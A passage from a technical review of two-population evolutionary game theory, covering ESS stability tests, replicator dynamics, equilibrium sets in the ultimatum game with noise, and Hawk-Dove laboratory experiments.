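| 1/4 to 1/3 | all Hawks in 1 and all Doves in 2; a few Hawks in 1 and all Hawks in 2 |
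| 1/3 to 1/2 | all Hawks in 1 and all Doves in 2 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | all Hawks in 1 and a minority of Hawks in 2 |
| above 2/3 | both populations mixed |

As w increases, the paradoxical convention, in which the side with more to gain gives way, disappears first. At w = 1, each population plays only against itself, and the Hawk shares are 3/4 in population 1 and 1/2 in population 2. At w = 0, the mixed equilibrium has Hawk shares of 1/2 in population 1 and 3/4 in population 2.

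### Three ways to compare residents with newcomers

An ESS is supposed to be a strategy whose stability one can check from payoffs, without tracing how the population changes over time. With two populations, the right check is not obvious, because newcomers may do better in one population and worse in the other. Dubey and colleagues (2025) sort the definitions in the literature into three families.

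Let (x̂, ŷ) be the pair to be tested and (x, y) a nearby state pair that newcomers have brought about. Define

E₁ = (x̂ − x)·(Ay + Cx)

E₂ = (ŷ − y)·(Bx + Dy).

E₁ is what individuals who behave like the original population 1 would earn at the new state pair, minus what population 1 now earns on average. If E₁ is positive, the original mixture does better than the disturbed one. E₂ is defined the same way for population 2.

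- The "and" test requires E₁ and E₂ both to be positive whenever both populations deviate.
- The "sum" test, which goes back to Taylor, requires E₁ + E₂ to be positive at every nearby state pair.
- The "or" test requires at least one of them to be positive at every nearby state pair. This is Ross Cressman's two-species ESS.

Every pair that passes any of these tests is a Nash equilibrium, and every strict equilibrium passes all three, so the tests give different results only for equilibria that are not strict.

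For a mixed pair in a bimatrix game with two strategies on each side, E₁ = −fpq and E₂ = −gpq. Since pq is positive for some deviations and negative for others, none of E₁, E₂ and E₁ + E₂ is always positive. So no mixed pair in a bimatrix game passes the "and" test or the "sum" test, which agrees with Selten's theorem.

The result of the "or" test depends on whether newcomers must appear in both populations at once. If they must, every centre of a two-strategy game passes, because f and g have opposite signs and one of the two quantities is positive whenever both populations deviate. Cressman also allowed newcomers in one population alone, and the resulting ties exclude every mixed pair, as explained in the previous section.

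The convention matters for pure pairs as well. Suppose that in both populations the two strategies do equally well against strategy 1, and strategy 1 earns 1 more against strategy 2. Everyone using strategy 1 is then an equilibrium, but not a strict one. If newcomers with strategy 2 appear in both populations, they earn less than the residents in both, so the pair passes the "and" test. If they appear in only one population, they tie, so it fails the "sum" test and Cressman's test. The replicator equations here are

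dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁)(1 − y₁) and dy₁/dt = y₁(1 − y₁)(1 − x₁),

and they keep the ratio y₁/x₁ constant. If strategy 1 starts with 80 per cent of population 1 and 90 per cent of population 2, it takes over population 2 entirely and stops at 89 per cent in population 1. The populations stay close to the equilibrium but do not return to it.

In bimatrix games, a stability test that requires newcomers in both populations admits exactly the kinds of pair that do not attract nearby paths. Dubey and colleagues still find this looser test useful, because a mixed pair that passes it can attract nearby paths under other dynamics, such as Maynard Smith's version of the replicator equation.

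### Mixed pairs once C and D matter

Within-role payoffs add the terms −cp² to E₁ and −dq² to E₂. If c and d are negative, each term is positive whenever its population deviates, so newcomers who appear in only one population do worse than the residents. Mixed pairs can then pass Cressman's test without a special convention about newcomers.

In the Hawk-Dove example,

E₁ = 2wp² + 2(1 − w)pq

E₂ = 2wq² + 2(1 − w)pq.

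Their sum is positive for all deviations exactly when w is above 1/2. The "or" test gives the same threshold, since deviations of equal size and opposite sign make both quantities negative when w is below 1/2. So both tests give the same result as the eigenvalues here.

The "and" test is far stricter. If p is tiny compared with q and has the opposite sign, E₁ is negative for any w below 1, so the half-and-half pair passes only when the populations never meet. The same argument shows that in every game with two strategies on each side, a mixed pair can pass the "and" test only if the cross-effects on the mixed populations are zero. This holds in the example Dubey and colleagues give of a mixed pair that passes, where the second strategy in each population earns 1/3 more than the first against the other population, whatever that other population does.

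The "sum" and "or" tests can also disagree, and Dubey and colleagues construct a game that shows this. Its payoff advantages are

F = 2.5 − 0.75x₁ − 3y₁

G = 7x₁ − 0.75y₁ − 3.5,

and its mixed equilibrium has 57 per cent of population 1 and 69 per cent of population 2 using strategy 1. There

E₁ = 0.75p² + 3pq and E₂ = 0.75q² − 7pq.

E₁ is positive when p and q have the same sign, and E₂ is positive when they have opposite signs. If one of them is zero, the other population's quantity is positive. The pair therefore passes the "or" test. It fails the "sum" test, because the sum is −2.5p² when p and q are equal. Nearby paths still spiral in to the pair, and each turn is a little more than a third of the size of the last. Without the within-role payoffs, the game would have a centre instead.

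### Which tests guarantee an attractor

The "sum" test failed here because it weights payoffs in the two populations equally, though payoffs in different roles need not be on the same scale. Giving E₂ a weight of 3/7 instead makes the pq terms cancel, and E₁ + (3/7)E₂ is positive for every deviation.

Dubey and colleagues report a theorem of Cressman's that such a weight always exists for a two-species ESS that uses all strategies. Plotting the point (E₁, E₂) for every possible deviation shows why. Both quantities are quadratic in the deviations, and the points fill a wedge with its tip at the origin. Under the "or" test, the wedge avoids the quadrant where both quantities are zero or negative. A straight line through the origin can then separate the wedge from that quadrant, and its slope gives the weight r for which E₁ + rE₂ is always positive.

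The weight leads directly to a proof of stability. Consider

V = Σ x̂ᵢ ln(x̂ᵢ/xᵢ) + r Σ ŷⱼ ln(ŷⱼ/yⱼ).

V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Under the replicator equations, ln xᵢ changes at a rate equal to strategy i's payoff minus the average. Weighting these rates by x̂ᵢ and adding them up gives E₁, and the same calculation for population 2 gives E₂. Therefore

dV/dt = −(E₁ + rE₂),

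so V falls until the populations reach the equilibrium. Since E₁ + rE₂ is quadratic, it is positive far from the equilibrium if it is positive nearby. A two-species ESS that uses all strategies therefore attracts every path on which all strategies are present at the start.

This proof fails for bimatrix games. In the courtship game, the points (E₁, E₂) are all multiples of (−12, 8), so the wedge is a straight line through the origin. With r = 1.5, E₁ + rE₂ is zero for every deviation, so V is constant along each path. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, V is the conserved quantity H that keeps the paths on closed loops.

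| Test | Can a mixed pair pass in a bimatrix game? | Can one pass with within-role payoffs? | Does passing imply asymptotic stability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | no | only without cross-effects | not for every pure pair |
| "sum" | no | yes | yes |
| "or", newcomers in one or both populations | no | yes | yes |
| "or", newcomers in both populations | yes, at centres | yes | no |

The proof above, with r = 1, works for the "sum" test, including for pure pairs. Pure pairs that pass only Cressman's test need a proof that uses more advanced mathematics.

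None of the tests picks out every attractor. For two strategies in each role, a mixed pair is a two-species ESS exactly when c and d are both negative and cd is greater than fg. The eigenvalues require less, because a positive own-effect in one population can be offset by a negative one in the other. For example, let

F = (x₁ − ½) − 4(y₁ − ½) and G = 4(x₁ − ½) − 2(y₁ − ½).

In this game, newcomers who appear only in population 1 do better than its residents, so the half-and-half pair is not a two-species ESS. Nearby paths still converge to the pair because selection in population 2 is fast enough to reverse each disturbance. If population 2 evolved at a third of this speed, nearby paths would move away from the pair.

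A two-species ESS does not depend on speed in this way. If population 2 changes k times as fast, the proof still works if we divide the weight r by k. So in two-strategy games, apart from borderline cases, the mixed pairs that pass Cressman's test are exactly those that attract at every relative speed. This is useful because biologists seldom know how fast two species evolve relative to each other.

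When an individual meets several opponents at once, payoffs contain products of shares, so E₁ and E₂ are no longer quadratic. Dubey and colleagues examined such a game with three players in each encounter. When the within-role payoffs were small, no single weight r made E₁ + rE₂ positive over the whole square of state pairs, but the mixed two-species ESS still attracted nearby paths. They conjecture that it always does, and they found no counterexample in a numerical search.

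### How often mixed pairs exist and attract

Real payoffs are rarely known exactly, so it helps to know how common stable mixtures are among games in general. In *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, Song, Duong and Han (2026) drew every payoff independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each population has two strategies, and encounters within and between populations have equal weight.

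| Payoffs arise | Both populations mixed: exists | Both mixed: exists and attracts | One given population mixed, the other all on one given strategy: exists | Same: exists and attracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only between roles | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only within roles | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| between and within | 0.216 | 0.054 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

An interior rest point exists if F and G each have opposite signs at the two ends of their ranges. The signs at the two ends are independent, so each function meets this condition with probability 1/2, which gives the quarter in the first row. The second row can be derived the same way.

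In the last two rows, one in four interior rest points attracts. Reversing the sign of every payoff in population 1 leaves the rest point in place, because F is still zero there, but reverses the direction of selection in that population. Reversing the payoffs in neither population, only population 1, only population 2, or both gives four equally likely games with the same interior rest point. The product of the eigenvalues is positive in exactly two of them. These two games are time reversals of each other, so the rest point attracts in one and repels in the other. When payoffs arise only between the roles, the sum of the eigenvalues is zero, and these two games have centres instead.

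Song and colleagues call any rest point an "equilibrium", whether or not it is a Nash equilibrium. They count an average of 5.5 equilibria in a game with both kinds of payoff, including all four corners of the square in every game. A corner is a Nash equilibrium only a quarter of the time, and a rest point on a side half of the time, so the average number of Nash equilibria is about 1.9. Their figures for interior rest points need no correction, because all strategies are in use there and earn the same. Their figures for attractors need none either, because attractors are Nash equilibria by the folk theorem.

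Of a million simulated games with payoffs both within and between roles, 65 per cent had exactly one attracting rest point, 35 per cent had several, and 0.7 per cent had none. Without payoffs within roles, 12.5 per cent of two-strategy games have no attracting rest point. In one of the simulated games without one, the paths approach a cycle along the edges of the square, passing close to each corner in turn.

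These probabilities depend on which quantities are drawn at random. When Song and colleagues drew the coefficients of F and G directly instead of the payoffs, the chance of an interior rest point fell from 0.216 to 1/12, and the chance of one that attracts fell to 1/48. The results differ because several coefficients contain the same payoffs, so the coefficients are correlated when the payoffs are drawn at random. With three populations, 9 per cent of games have a rest point where all three are mixed, and that point attracts in only 1 per cent.

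### When generations do not overlap

All the guarantees so far are for continuous time. Strong competition within a role can have the opposite effect if the whole population changes once per generation. Dubey and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, study the rule

new xᵢ = xᵢ + xᵢ ((Ay + Cx)ᵢ − x·(Ay + Cx)),

with the corresponding rule for population 2. In one of their examples,

F = 3.5 − 9x₁ + 2y₁ and G = 3.5 − 9y₁ + 2x₁.

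The half-and-half pair passes the "sum" and "or" tests, and it attracts in continuous time, with eigenvalues −1.75 and −2.75. Under the discrete rule, each generation multiplies a small deviation by 1 plus the eigenvalue, which is −0.75 or −1.75. Deviations multiplied by −1.75 land on the other side of the equilibrium, farther away than they started. If all payoffs were half as large, the factors would be 0.125 and −0.375, and the equilibrium would attract under the discrete rule too.

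The populations in this example end up alternating between two state pairs. In one generation strategy 1 has a share of about 0.8 in population 1 and 0.3 in population 2, and in the next generation the shares swap. The starting point determines whether the populations reach this cycle or a second one of the same kind.

Stronger competition leads to more complicated motion. In another series of examples, the own-effect in population 2 is −8 and both cross-effects are 0.5. When the own-effect in population 1 is −8, the populations settle at the mixed pair. At −10 they alternate between two state pairs, at −11.3 their states repeat every four generations, and at −11.7 their motion is chaotic. In continuous time, the mixed pair would attract the populations in all four cases.

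### An equilibrium notion for cycles

A population on such a cycle is not at a Nash equilibrium, so Dubey and colleagues looked for a payoff condition that a whole cycle satisfies. With two strategies, the shares return to their starting values after one cycle, so the changes x₁(1 − x₁)F must add up to zero. The probability that two random members of the population use different strategies is 2x₁(1 − x₁), which they call the population's heterogeneity. Both strategies therefore earn the same total over the cycle when each generation's payoffs are weighted by its heterogeneity. For a cycle of length one, this is the support rule for a mixed equilibrium.

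In the example, strategy 1 earns about 3.1 less than strategy 2 in the generation when its share is 0.8, and about 2.2 more when its share is 0.3. Over the two generations it earns 0.9 less in total, but its share does not fall, because the loss and the gain cancel when each is weighted by the heterogeneity in that generation. The heterogeneity is 0.31 when strategy 1 is common and 0.43 when it is rarer.

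The counterpart of a two-species ESS compares the cycle with nearby paths. Newcomers shift the populations slightly away from one state pair of the cycle, and the disturbed populations then evolve for as many generations as the cycle has. In at least one of the two populations, the original state must earn a higher total payoff against the disturbed populations, using the same weights, than the newcomers' starting state does. Dubey and colleagues prove that every asymptotically stable cycle meets this condition.

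They also propose a version based on information theory, in which the quantity V from the stability proof is the relative entropy, a measure of the distance between two population states. This version adds up unweighted payoffs over the cycle, and the original state must earn more than the disturbed populations themselves, again in at least one population.

These conditions are weaker guides than the ESS tests for single state pairs. Some unstable cycles also meet the weighted condition, so it can rule out that a cycle attracts but cannot prove it. Every cycle of length two satisfies the information version, so that version cannot distinguish stable cycles of this length from unstable ones. For longer cycles, the evidence for the information version is numerical, and the proofs about stability cover only two strategies in each role.

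The conditions also lose the main advantage of an equilibrium calculation, because the payoffs to be added depend on the state pairs that follow the first one, and finding those requires applying the discrete rule generation by generation. A different rule of change would need a different weighting. The approach may also have no use in bimatrix games, since an extensive numerical search by Dubey and colleagues found no periodic cycles there, although they could not prove that none exist.

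## Connected sets of equilibria and the ultimatum game

Randomly drawn payoffs almost never contain ties, so Song and colleagues give rest points with only one mixed population a probability of zero when payoffs arise only between the roles. In many real encounters, however, the rules guarantee a tie. If one side's move ends the encounter, the other side's strategies earn the same when they differ only in what they would have done next. For example, a shop owner who would start a price war against any new competitor earns the same as one who would not, as long as no competitor opens.

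Every mixture of the tied strategies is then a best response. If the move that ends the encounter is a best response to a range of these mixtures, each mixture in that range belongs to an equilibrium, and the equilibria form a line or a larger connected set instead of separate points.

The standard example is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. When all offers are generous, a responder's willingness to refuse a low offer doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

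### A game over ten units

Suppose that the sum is 10, and that proposers offer either 5 or 2. Some responders accept everything, and others reject an offer of 2. Each cell gives the proposer's payoff first:

| | Responder rejects 2 | Responder accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 2 | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| Proposer offers 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Let x₁ be the share of proposers who make the low offer and y₁ the share of responders who reject it. A low offer earns 8(1 − y₁) on average and a fair one always earns 5, so the advantage of low offers is 3 − 8y₁, which is positive when fewer than 3/8 of responders reject them. The advantage of rejecting is −2x₁, because a responder loses 2 each time it rejects a low offer.

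In the one strict equilibrium, all offers are low and everyone accepts them. In all the others, every offer is fair and at least 3/8 of responders would reject a low one. These equilibria form a line segment on one side of the square of state pairs. The points on that side where fewer than 3/8 of responders would reject a low offer are rest points but not equilibria, since a low offer would earn more than 5.

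Game theorists usually predict the strict equilibrium because it is the only subgame-perfect one, meaning that everyone's plan is a best response even in situations that do not arise. A responder who is offered 2 does better to accept it. Experiments with people have cast doubt on this prediction. According to *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game* (van Schoor, 2025), proposers typically offer between 30 and 50 per cent of the money, and responders often reject offers below 20 per cent.

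### Which way the populations go

The replicator equations are

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁)(3 − 8y₁)

dy₁/dt = −2x₁y₁(1 − y₁).

The share of rejecters falls whenever anyone makes a low offer, and it never rises. If it starts below 3/8, low offers spread until they take over. If it starts above 3/8, low offers become rarer while the rejecters decline, and the outcome depends on which happens faster. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating, as for the earlier games, shows that

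y₁³(1 − y₁)⁵ / (1 − x₁)²

stays constant along each path. On the line of fair offers, where x₁ is zero, this quantity is at most 0.00503, which it reaches at y₁ = 3/8. A path that starts above 3/8 with a smaller value therefore ends on the line, and one with a larger value passes below 3/8 and goes to the strict equilibrium.

If half the responders are rejecters at the start, fair offers win only if fewer than 12 per cent of offers are low. With 60 per cent rejecters the limit is 34 per cent, and with 80 per cent it is 82 per cent. About a third of starting points lead to fair offers. If proposers adjust twice as fast as responders, the fraction rises to 41 per cent, because low offers disappear before they do the rejecters much harm.

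Every point on the line where the share of rejecters is above 3/8 is Lyapunov stable. Suppose 60 per cent of responders are rejecters and 5 per cent of proposers start making low offers. The low offers die out, and the share of rejecters falls to 58.6 per cent. The populations stay close to where they started but do not return, so no single point on the line attracts all nearby states. The end point at 3/8 is unstable, since a slightly smaller share of rejecters is enough for low offers to spread.

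### Drift along the line

Rejecting low offers is weakly dominated because it never earns more than accepting everything and sometimes earns less. Strictly dominated strategies always die out under the replicator equation, but weakly dominated ones can survive. The logarithm of the ratio of rejecters to accepters falls at the rate 2x₁, where x₁ is the share of proposers making low offers. When rejecters drive out low offers exponentially fast, the total fall is finite, so some rejecters remain.

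Repeated disturbances add up, however, because nothing restores the share of rejecters afterwards. If 60 per cent of responders are rejecters at the start and 10 per cent of proposers switch to low offers from time to time, the share of rejecters falls to 57 per cent after the first burst, 53 per cent after the second and 48 per cent after the third. After the fourth, the populations move to the strict equilibrium.

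In finite populations, chance has a similar effect even if nobody makes low offers. Rejecters and accepters then earn the same, so if responders copy each other at random, the share of rejecters drifts with no average change. Starting from 60 per cent, it reaches 3/8 before 100 per cent with probability 0.4/0.625, or 64 per cent. Below 3/8, a single proposer who tries a low offer earns more than the others. Selection does not oppose this neutral drift, though it is slow in large populations.

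### When a whole set attracts

No single point on the line attracts nearby paths, but the line as a whole might. A set of rest points is asymptotically stable if paths that start close to it stay close and approach the set, though not necessarily any particular point in it.

Balkenborg (1994), in *Strictness and Evolutionary Stability*, extended the idea of a strict equilibrium to sets. A set of Nash equilibria is a strict equilibrium set if, whenever (x̂, ŷ) belongs to it and some state x earns as much against ŷ as x̂ does, (x, ŷ) belongs to it too, and the same holds for population 2. A strict equilibrium is a strict equilibrium set with one member. Hofbauer and Sigmund state the theorem that, for bimatrix games under the replicator equations, a set of rest points is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium set. This generalises the result that a single point is asymptotically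 stable only if it is a strict equilibrium.

The line of fair offers fails the definition. At its lower end, where 3/8 of responders are rejecters, low offers earn 5, as much as fair ones. The set would therefore have to include the state in which everyone makes low offers to these responders, but that state is not an equilibrium, because the rejecters could earn 2 by accepting. At any other point on the line, responders earn the same whether or not they would reject low offers, so the set would have to include the state in which all offers are fair and everyone accepts everything. That state is not an equilibrium either, because a low offer would earn 8 instead of 5.

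The line does not attract all nearby populations. Just below its end there are rest points with fair offers and slightly too few rejecters to deter low offers, and populations that start there stay there. Adding these rest points to the set does not help, since a few low offers would then spread and carry the populations away from it.

For the whole side of the square to attract, fair offers must be best whatever the responders do. Suppose a proposer whose low offer is accepted pays a fine of 4 and so keeps 4. Low offers then always earn less than the 5 from a fair offer, and every state pair with only fair offers is an equilibrium. Together these pairs form a strict equilibrium set, which attracts every path on which fair offers are present. Populations that start with half low offers and half rejecters end with 38 per cent rejecters, and other starting points lead to other shares of rejecters.

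Hofbauer and Sigmund add that a strict equilibrium set consists of finitely many whole faces of the space of state pairs. A line that stops at 3/8 is only part of a face, so it cannot be a strict equilibrium set. This result gives a test that uses only the payoff table. The test starts with a pure equilibrium, adds every pure pair that one population can reach by switching to an equally good strategy, and repeats this for each added pair. If all the pairs are equilibria, then they and the mixtures in which only these pairs meet form a strict equilibrium set. In the ten-unit game, if the test starts from fair offers and rejecters, it fails at the first step because it adds fair offers with accepters, which is not an equilibrium.

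Balkenborg and Schlag, in *Evolutionary Stability in Asymmetric Population Games* (1995), reached the same sets by comparing the payoffs of residents and mutants. They required that whenever mutants from outside the set enter both populations, selection drives out at least one of the two mutant groups. In *On the Evolutionary Selection of Nash Equilibrium Components* (2001), they showed that for certain other selection dynamics, every closed and connected set of rest points that is asymptotically stable and contains a pure pair is a strict equilibrium set.

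### A steady inflow of other strategies

The theorem describes selection alone. In real populations people also make mistakes and experiment, so a few low offers keep being made. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) shows that fair offers can persist if responders make mistakes too, even though the low offers select against responders who reject them.

In their model, some players mistake the game for another and adopt a strategy at random. In the ten-unit game, this adds δ₁(½ − x₁) to the first replicator equation and δ₂(½ − y₁) to the second, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the small noise levels of proposers and responders. The noise pulls each population towards an even split between its two strategies.

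Near the line, low offers can no longer vanish. They settle at the share where the inflow, about δ₁/2, replaces what selection removes, which is about x₁(8y₁ − 3). So x₁ is about δ₁/(2(8y₁ − 3)), and selection removes rejecters at the rate

2x₁y₁(1 − y₁) = δ₁y₁(1 − y₁)/(8y₁ − 3).

Noise adds rejecters at the rate δ₂(½ − y₁) as long as they are a minority. Both rates are proportional to a noise level, so whether they can balance depends only on the ratio δ₂/δ₁, however small the noise is. In this game they can balance only if the ratio exceeds 4 + √15, or about 7.9. If responders are ten times as noisy as proposers, the populations can settle at fair offers with 46.6 per cent rejecters, and nearby paths converge to this state. If the share of rejecters falls below about 41 per cent, the populations move to low offers.

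Gale and colleagues analysed a game in which proposers offer 2 or 1 out of 4 units, and the fair offer of 2 is best if at least a third of responders reject the low one. In this game, a state near the line of fair-offer equilibria is stable only if the ratio of responder noise to proposer noise exceeds 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. As the noise shrinks, that state approaches a point on the line where between 41 and 50 per cent of responders reject low offers. Below the critical ratio, only the strict equilibrium attracts.

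Even then, fair offers can take a very long time to collapse. With noise levels of 0.001 for both sides in the ten-unit game, the share of rejecters takes about 700 units of time to fall from 60 per cent to 3/8. A burst of low offers dies out within a few units of time.

Gale and colleagues argue that responders are much noisier than proposers because people pay less attention when less is at stake. Near the line of equilibria, responders lose almost nothing by choosing the wrong strategy, whereas a proposer who makes a low offer often gets nothing. When Gale and colleagues let each population's noise depend on the gap between its best and worst payoffs, they found a stable state with fair offers without assuming that responders are noisier by nature.

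The argument also needs noise that produces enough rejecters. If an accepted low offer in the four-unit game earned 5 instead of 3, fair offers would be best only if at least 60 per cent of responders were rejecters. Noise that pulls towards one half could not maintain that share. In a public-good game, Gale and colleagues calculate that the first mover should contribute only if about 89 per cent of second movers would refuse to contribute. Their model therefore predicts the subgame-perfect outcome, which is roughly what Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth observed in experiments.

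### Forty possible offers

Gale and colleagues also simulated a game over 40 units. Proposers can offer any whole number from 1 to 40, and each responder has a threshold below which it rejects. Every number is an equilibrium if all proposers offer it and all responders demand it. Starting with equal shares of all strategies, the simulations ended with nearly all proposers making the same offer:

| Proposers' noise | Responders' noise 0.01 | Responders' noise 0.001 | Responders' noise 0.0001 |
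|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

In all nine cases offers first settled at 9, after about 12 units of time, and in six they later fell. When noise depended on the stakes, the final offer was 9 for all sixteen settings that Gale and colleagues tried, but it varied with the starting point. If all responders began with the same threshold between 1 and 9, the final offer usually equalled that threshold. Gale and colleagues warn against attaching importance to the value of 9, because noise that more often produces low thresholds leads to lower offers.

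Van Schoor noticed a puzzle in these results. A proposer keeps 31 by offering 9 and would keep 32 by offering 8, so at least 1 in 32 responders must reject 8 to stop proposers from lowering their offers. But uniform noise pulls the share of each of the 40 strategies towards only 1 in 40. The share with a threshold of 9 can be higher because responders who demand more than 9 earn almost nothing. Noise keeps creating them, but selection quickly replaces them with responders whose thresholds are 9 or less. Among those nine strategies, noise pulls each share towards 1 in 9. In van Schoor's simulation, 10.5 per cent of responders had a threshold of exactly 9, far more than needed.

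### Is noise a good explanation?

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, object that the result depends mostly on the assumed noise. A new threshold drawn at random from the whole range is usually higher than the low ones that selection favours, so mistakes push thresholds up on average. When they let mistakes change a strategy by only a few steps, the populations needed much higher mutation rates to reach the same average offers. They also point out that in any model where only noise keeps rejecters in the population, a higher threshold never earns more than a lower one, so high thresholds should be rarer. The thresholds people choose in experiments do not follow this pattern.

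Van Schoor objects that, in a model of individual learners that produces the same dynamics, fair offers require an implausibly large difference between the learning rates of proposers and responders. Random disturbances also upset the stable state in finite populations. Gale and colleagues themselves expected chance to lead to the subgame-perfect equilibrium eventually, but thought this would take too long to matter in experiments.

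Rejecting low offers can also survive because it can benefit the responder. If proposers sometimes learn how a responder behaved earlier, a responder who rejects low offers may receive better ones later, so the strategy is no longer weakly dominated. In van Schoor's models, very little information is enough to keep offers high if proposers make low offers only to responders they know will accept them. But high offers cannot get started this way in a population where low offers are already the norm. Fair offers can emerge there if proposers instead raise their offers to responders they know have rejected a low one, though the population shares then often oscillate. When both kinds of reputation are present, the populations can leave the low-offer state and settle at high offers.

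## Laboratory experiments with two populations

Laboratory experiments test whether learning and imitation change people's behaviour as selection would, because the subjects do not reproduce. The experimenter can set the payoffs, decide who meets whom and record every choice.

The earliest results on two populations seemed to contradict the theory. Friedman (1996), in *Equilibrium in Evolutionary Games*, ran 26 sessions with 6 to 24 players each. In his two-population Hawk-Dove games, the mixed pair is a saddle and only the two opposite pure pairs attract. Yet play stayed within two players of the mixed pair in 81 per cent of cases, and came within one player of a pure pair in only 14 per cent. His players chose simultaneously, for 10 to 16 rounds. Bouchez and Friedman (2000), in *Equilibrium Convergence in Normal Form Games*, re-examined the graphs and judged that many of these cases were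 slow departures from the mixed pair. This is plausible, since populations that start near a saddle leave it slowly.

### The same people in one population and in two

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, gave the process more time by letting players switch whenever they liked. Everyone had the same payoffs:

| Own choice | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
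|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 15 |
| Dove | 3 | 9 |

If a share z of the opponents play Hawk, playing Hawk earns 6 − 9z more than playing Dove. In a single population, selection should therefore bring the Hawk share to two thirds, where everyone earns 5. With two populations, one should become all Hawks and earn 15 while the other becomes all Doves and earns 3.

Seven of the eight sessions had 12 students and one had 10. Each session had 20 periods of two minutes. In half of the periods, the one-population periods, a player earned the average payoff against everyone else in the session. In the other half, the two-population periods, the player earned the average payoff against only the members of the other group. The groups stayed the same throughout. The choices were labeled A and B on the screen, and players did not know which matching rule was in force or when it changed. Four sessions began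 with one population and four with two. At the start of every period, the computer gave each player a random initial choice.

With one population, the Hawk share reached two thirds within seconds and stayed there. With two, it also rose at first, then fell about halfway from two thirds to the predicted one half as the two populations' behavior diverged.

| At the end of a period | One population: predicted | One population: observed | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: observed |
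|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in Hawk share between the groups | 21 points, by chance | 23 points | 100 points | about 60 points |
| Total payoff as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

The same people had the same payoffs under both rules, so the difference in their behavior must come from who met whom. The two groups did not separate completely into Hawks and Doves. The Hawk group had about one Dove among its five or six members, and the Dove group had one or two Hawks.

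The random initial choices also allowed a test of which pure pair the populations reach. If one group starts with more than two thirds Hawks and the other with fewer, any payoff-monotone rule leads to the pure pair in which the first group plays Hawk. When such a start favoured the previous period's Hawks, they became the Hawks again about 90 per cent of the time. When it favoured the other group, each group was about equally likely to become the Hawks. Other starts had no detectable effect, and the previous period's Hawks usually won again. The players evidently remembered who had won, while the replicator equation contains only the current shares. The results for starts that favour one group probably rest on few periods, because a group of six gets five or more Hawks by chance only one time in nine.

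The replicator equation explains part of the early rise in fighting under two populations. Both groups started with about half Hawks, so Hawk was at first the better choice for everyone, and both shares also rise under the equation. But when both groups start below two thirds Hawks, their average never exceeds two thirds under the equation. The observed average quickly reached or passed that level, most clearly in the later periods. Oprea and colleagues suspect vendettas, in which each group fights to avoid becoming the Doves until losses make one of them give in.

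Few players mixed. Most eventually kept to one choice, more often Hawk than Dove, according to the *Online Appendices* to the article. Friedman had found the same in his sessions. The state with two thirds Hawks was therefore a mixture of different kinds of player, which Nash's mass-action interpretation allows and Harsanyi's argument leads us to expect.

### Finding the switch between one population and two

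Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, used the same payoffs but varied w, the share of encounters within a player's own group. The replicator equation has an intermediate range of w here because the value of the resource is two thirds of the cost of injury, rather than half as in the earlier example. Above w = 1/2, both groups should settle at two thirds Hawks. Between 1/3 and 1/2, one group should be all Hawks and the other mixed. Below 1/3, one group should be all Hawks and the other all Doves.

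Benndorf and colleagues ran six sessions, each with two groups of 12 players, for a total of 144 people. Each session had six periods of 210 seconds, with w set to 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in varying order. The computer formed new groups for each period. Players saw one payoff table for meetings within their own group, another for meetings with the other group, and a graph of both groups' choices. The researchers measured separation, the difference between the groups' Hawk shares, over the last 60 seconds of each period.

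| Share w of encounters within the group | Predicted separation | Observed separation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | about 0.15 in three sessions; 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in the others |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions; 0.45 in one |
| 0 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

The switch happens in the predicted region, but more gradually than in theory and at a value of w that differs between sessions. Separation increased in every session when w fell from 0.6 to 0.4, and again when it fell to 0.2. A signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.031 for each step, the lowest possible with six sessions.

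The Hawk share was also lower than predicted at w = 0.6 and above, where the theory predicts mixed groups. It averaged 58 per cent instead of 67.

### Noise, slow learning or resistance

One explanation for the shortage of Hawks and the weak separation is that people respond to payoffs with errors. Stephenson (2018), in *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics*, notes that a later article by Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez found both patterns consistent with such errors. Under the usual model, the logit rule, a player who reconsiders chooses Hawk with odds of e^(λD) to 1, where D is Hawk's current payoff advantage and a larger λ means fewer errors. Errors pull every group towards an even split, which lowers a Hawk share of two thirds and mixes groups that would otherwise all play one strategy.

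The size of the effect is harder to match. With λ = 0.9, the rule gives a separation of 0.93 at w = 0, the same as the observed average, and a Hawk share of 61 per cent in the mixed state, which accounts for about two thirds of the observed shortfall. But this λ also lowers the switch from w = 1/2 to about 0.24. The groups should then not separate at w = 0.4, though they did in three sessions, and should reach a separation of only about 0.56 at w = 0.2, where five of the six sessions had 0.70 or more. Differences in noise between sessions could explain some of the scatter.

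Another possible explanation is that the periods were too short for the three sessions that did not separate. Under the replicator equation, a difference between the groups near the mixed pair grows at a rate of 2 when w = 0, but only 0.4 when w = 0.4. Slow learning cannot explain the shortage of Hawks, however, because a shortage common to both groups should vanish at a rate of 2 for any w. In the experiment of Oprea and colleagues, such a shortage vanished within seconds.

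In a larger experiment with 48 different coupled games, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) found that play ended further from the predicted state when the eigenvalues at that state were small. The cause is unclear, because small eigenvalues often go with small payoff differences, which slow learning and reduce the payoff a player loses by making an error.

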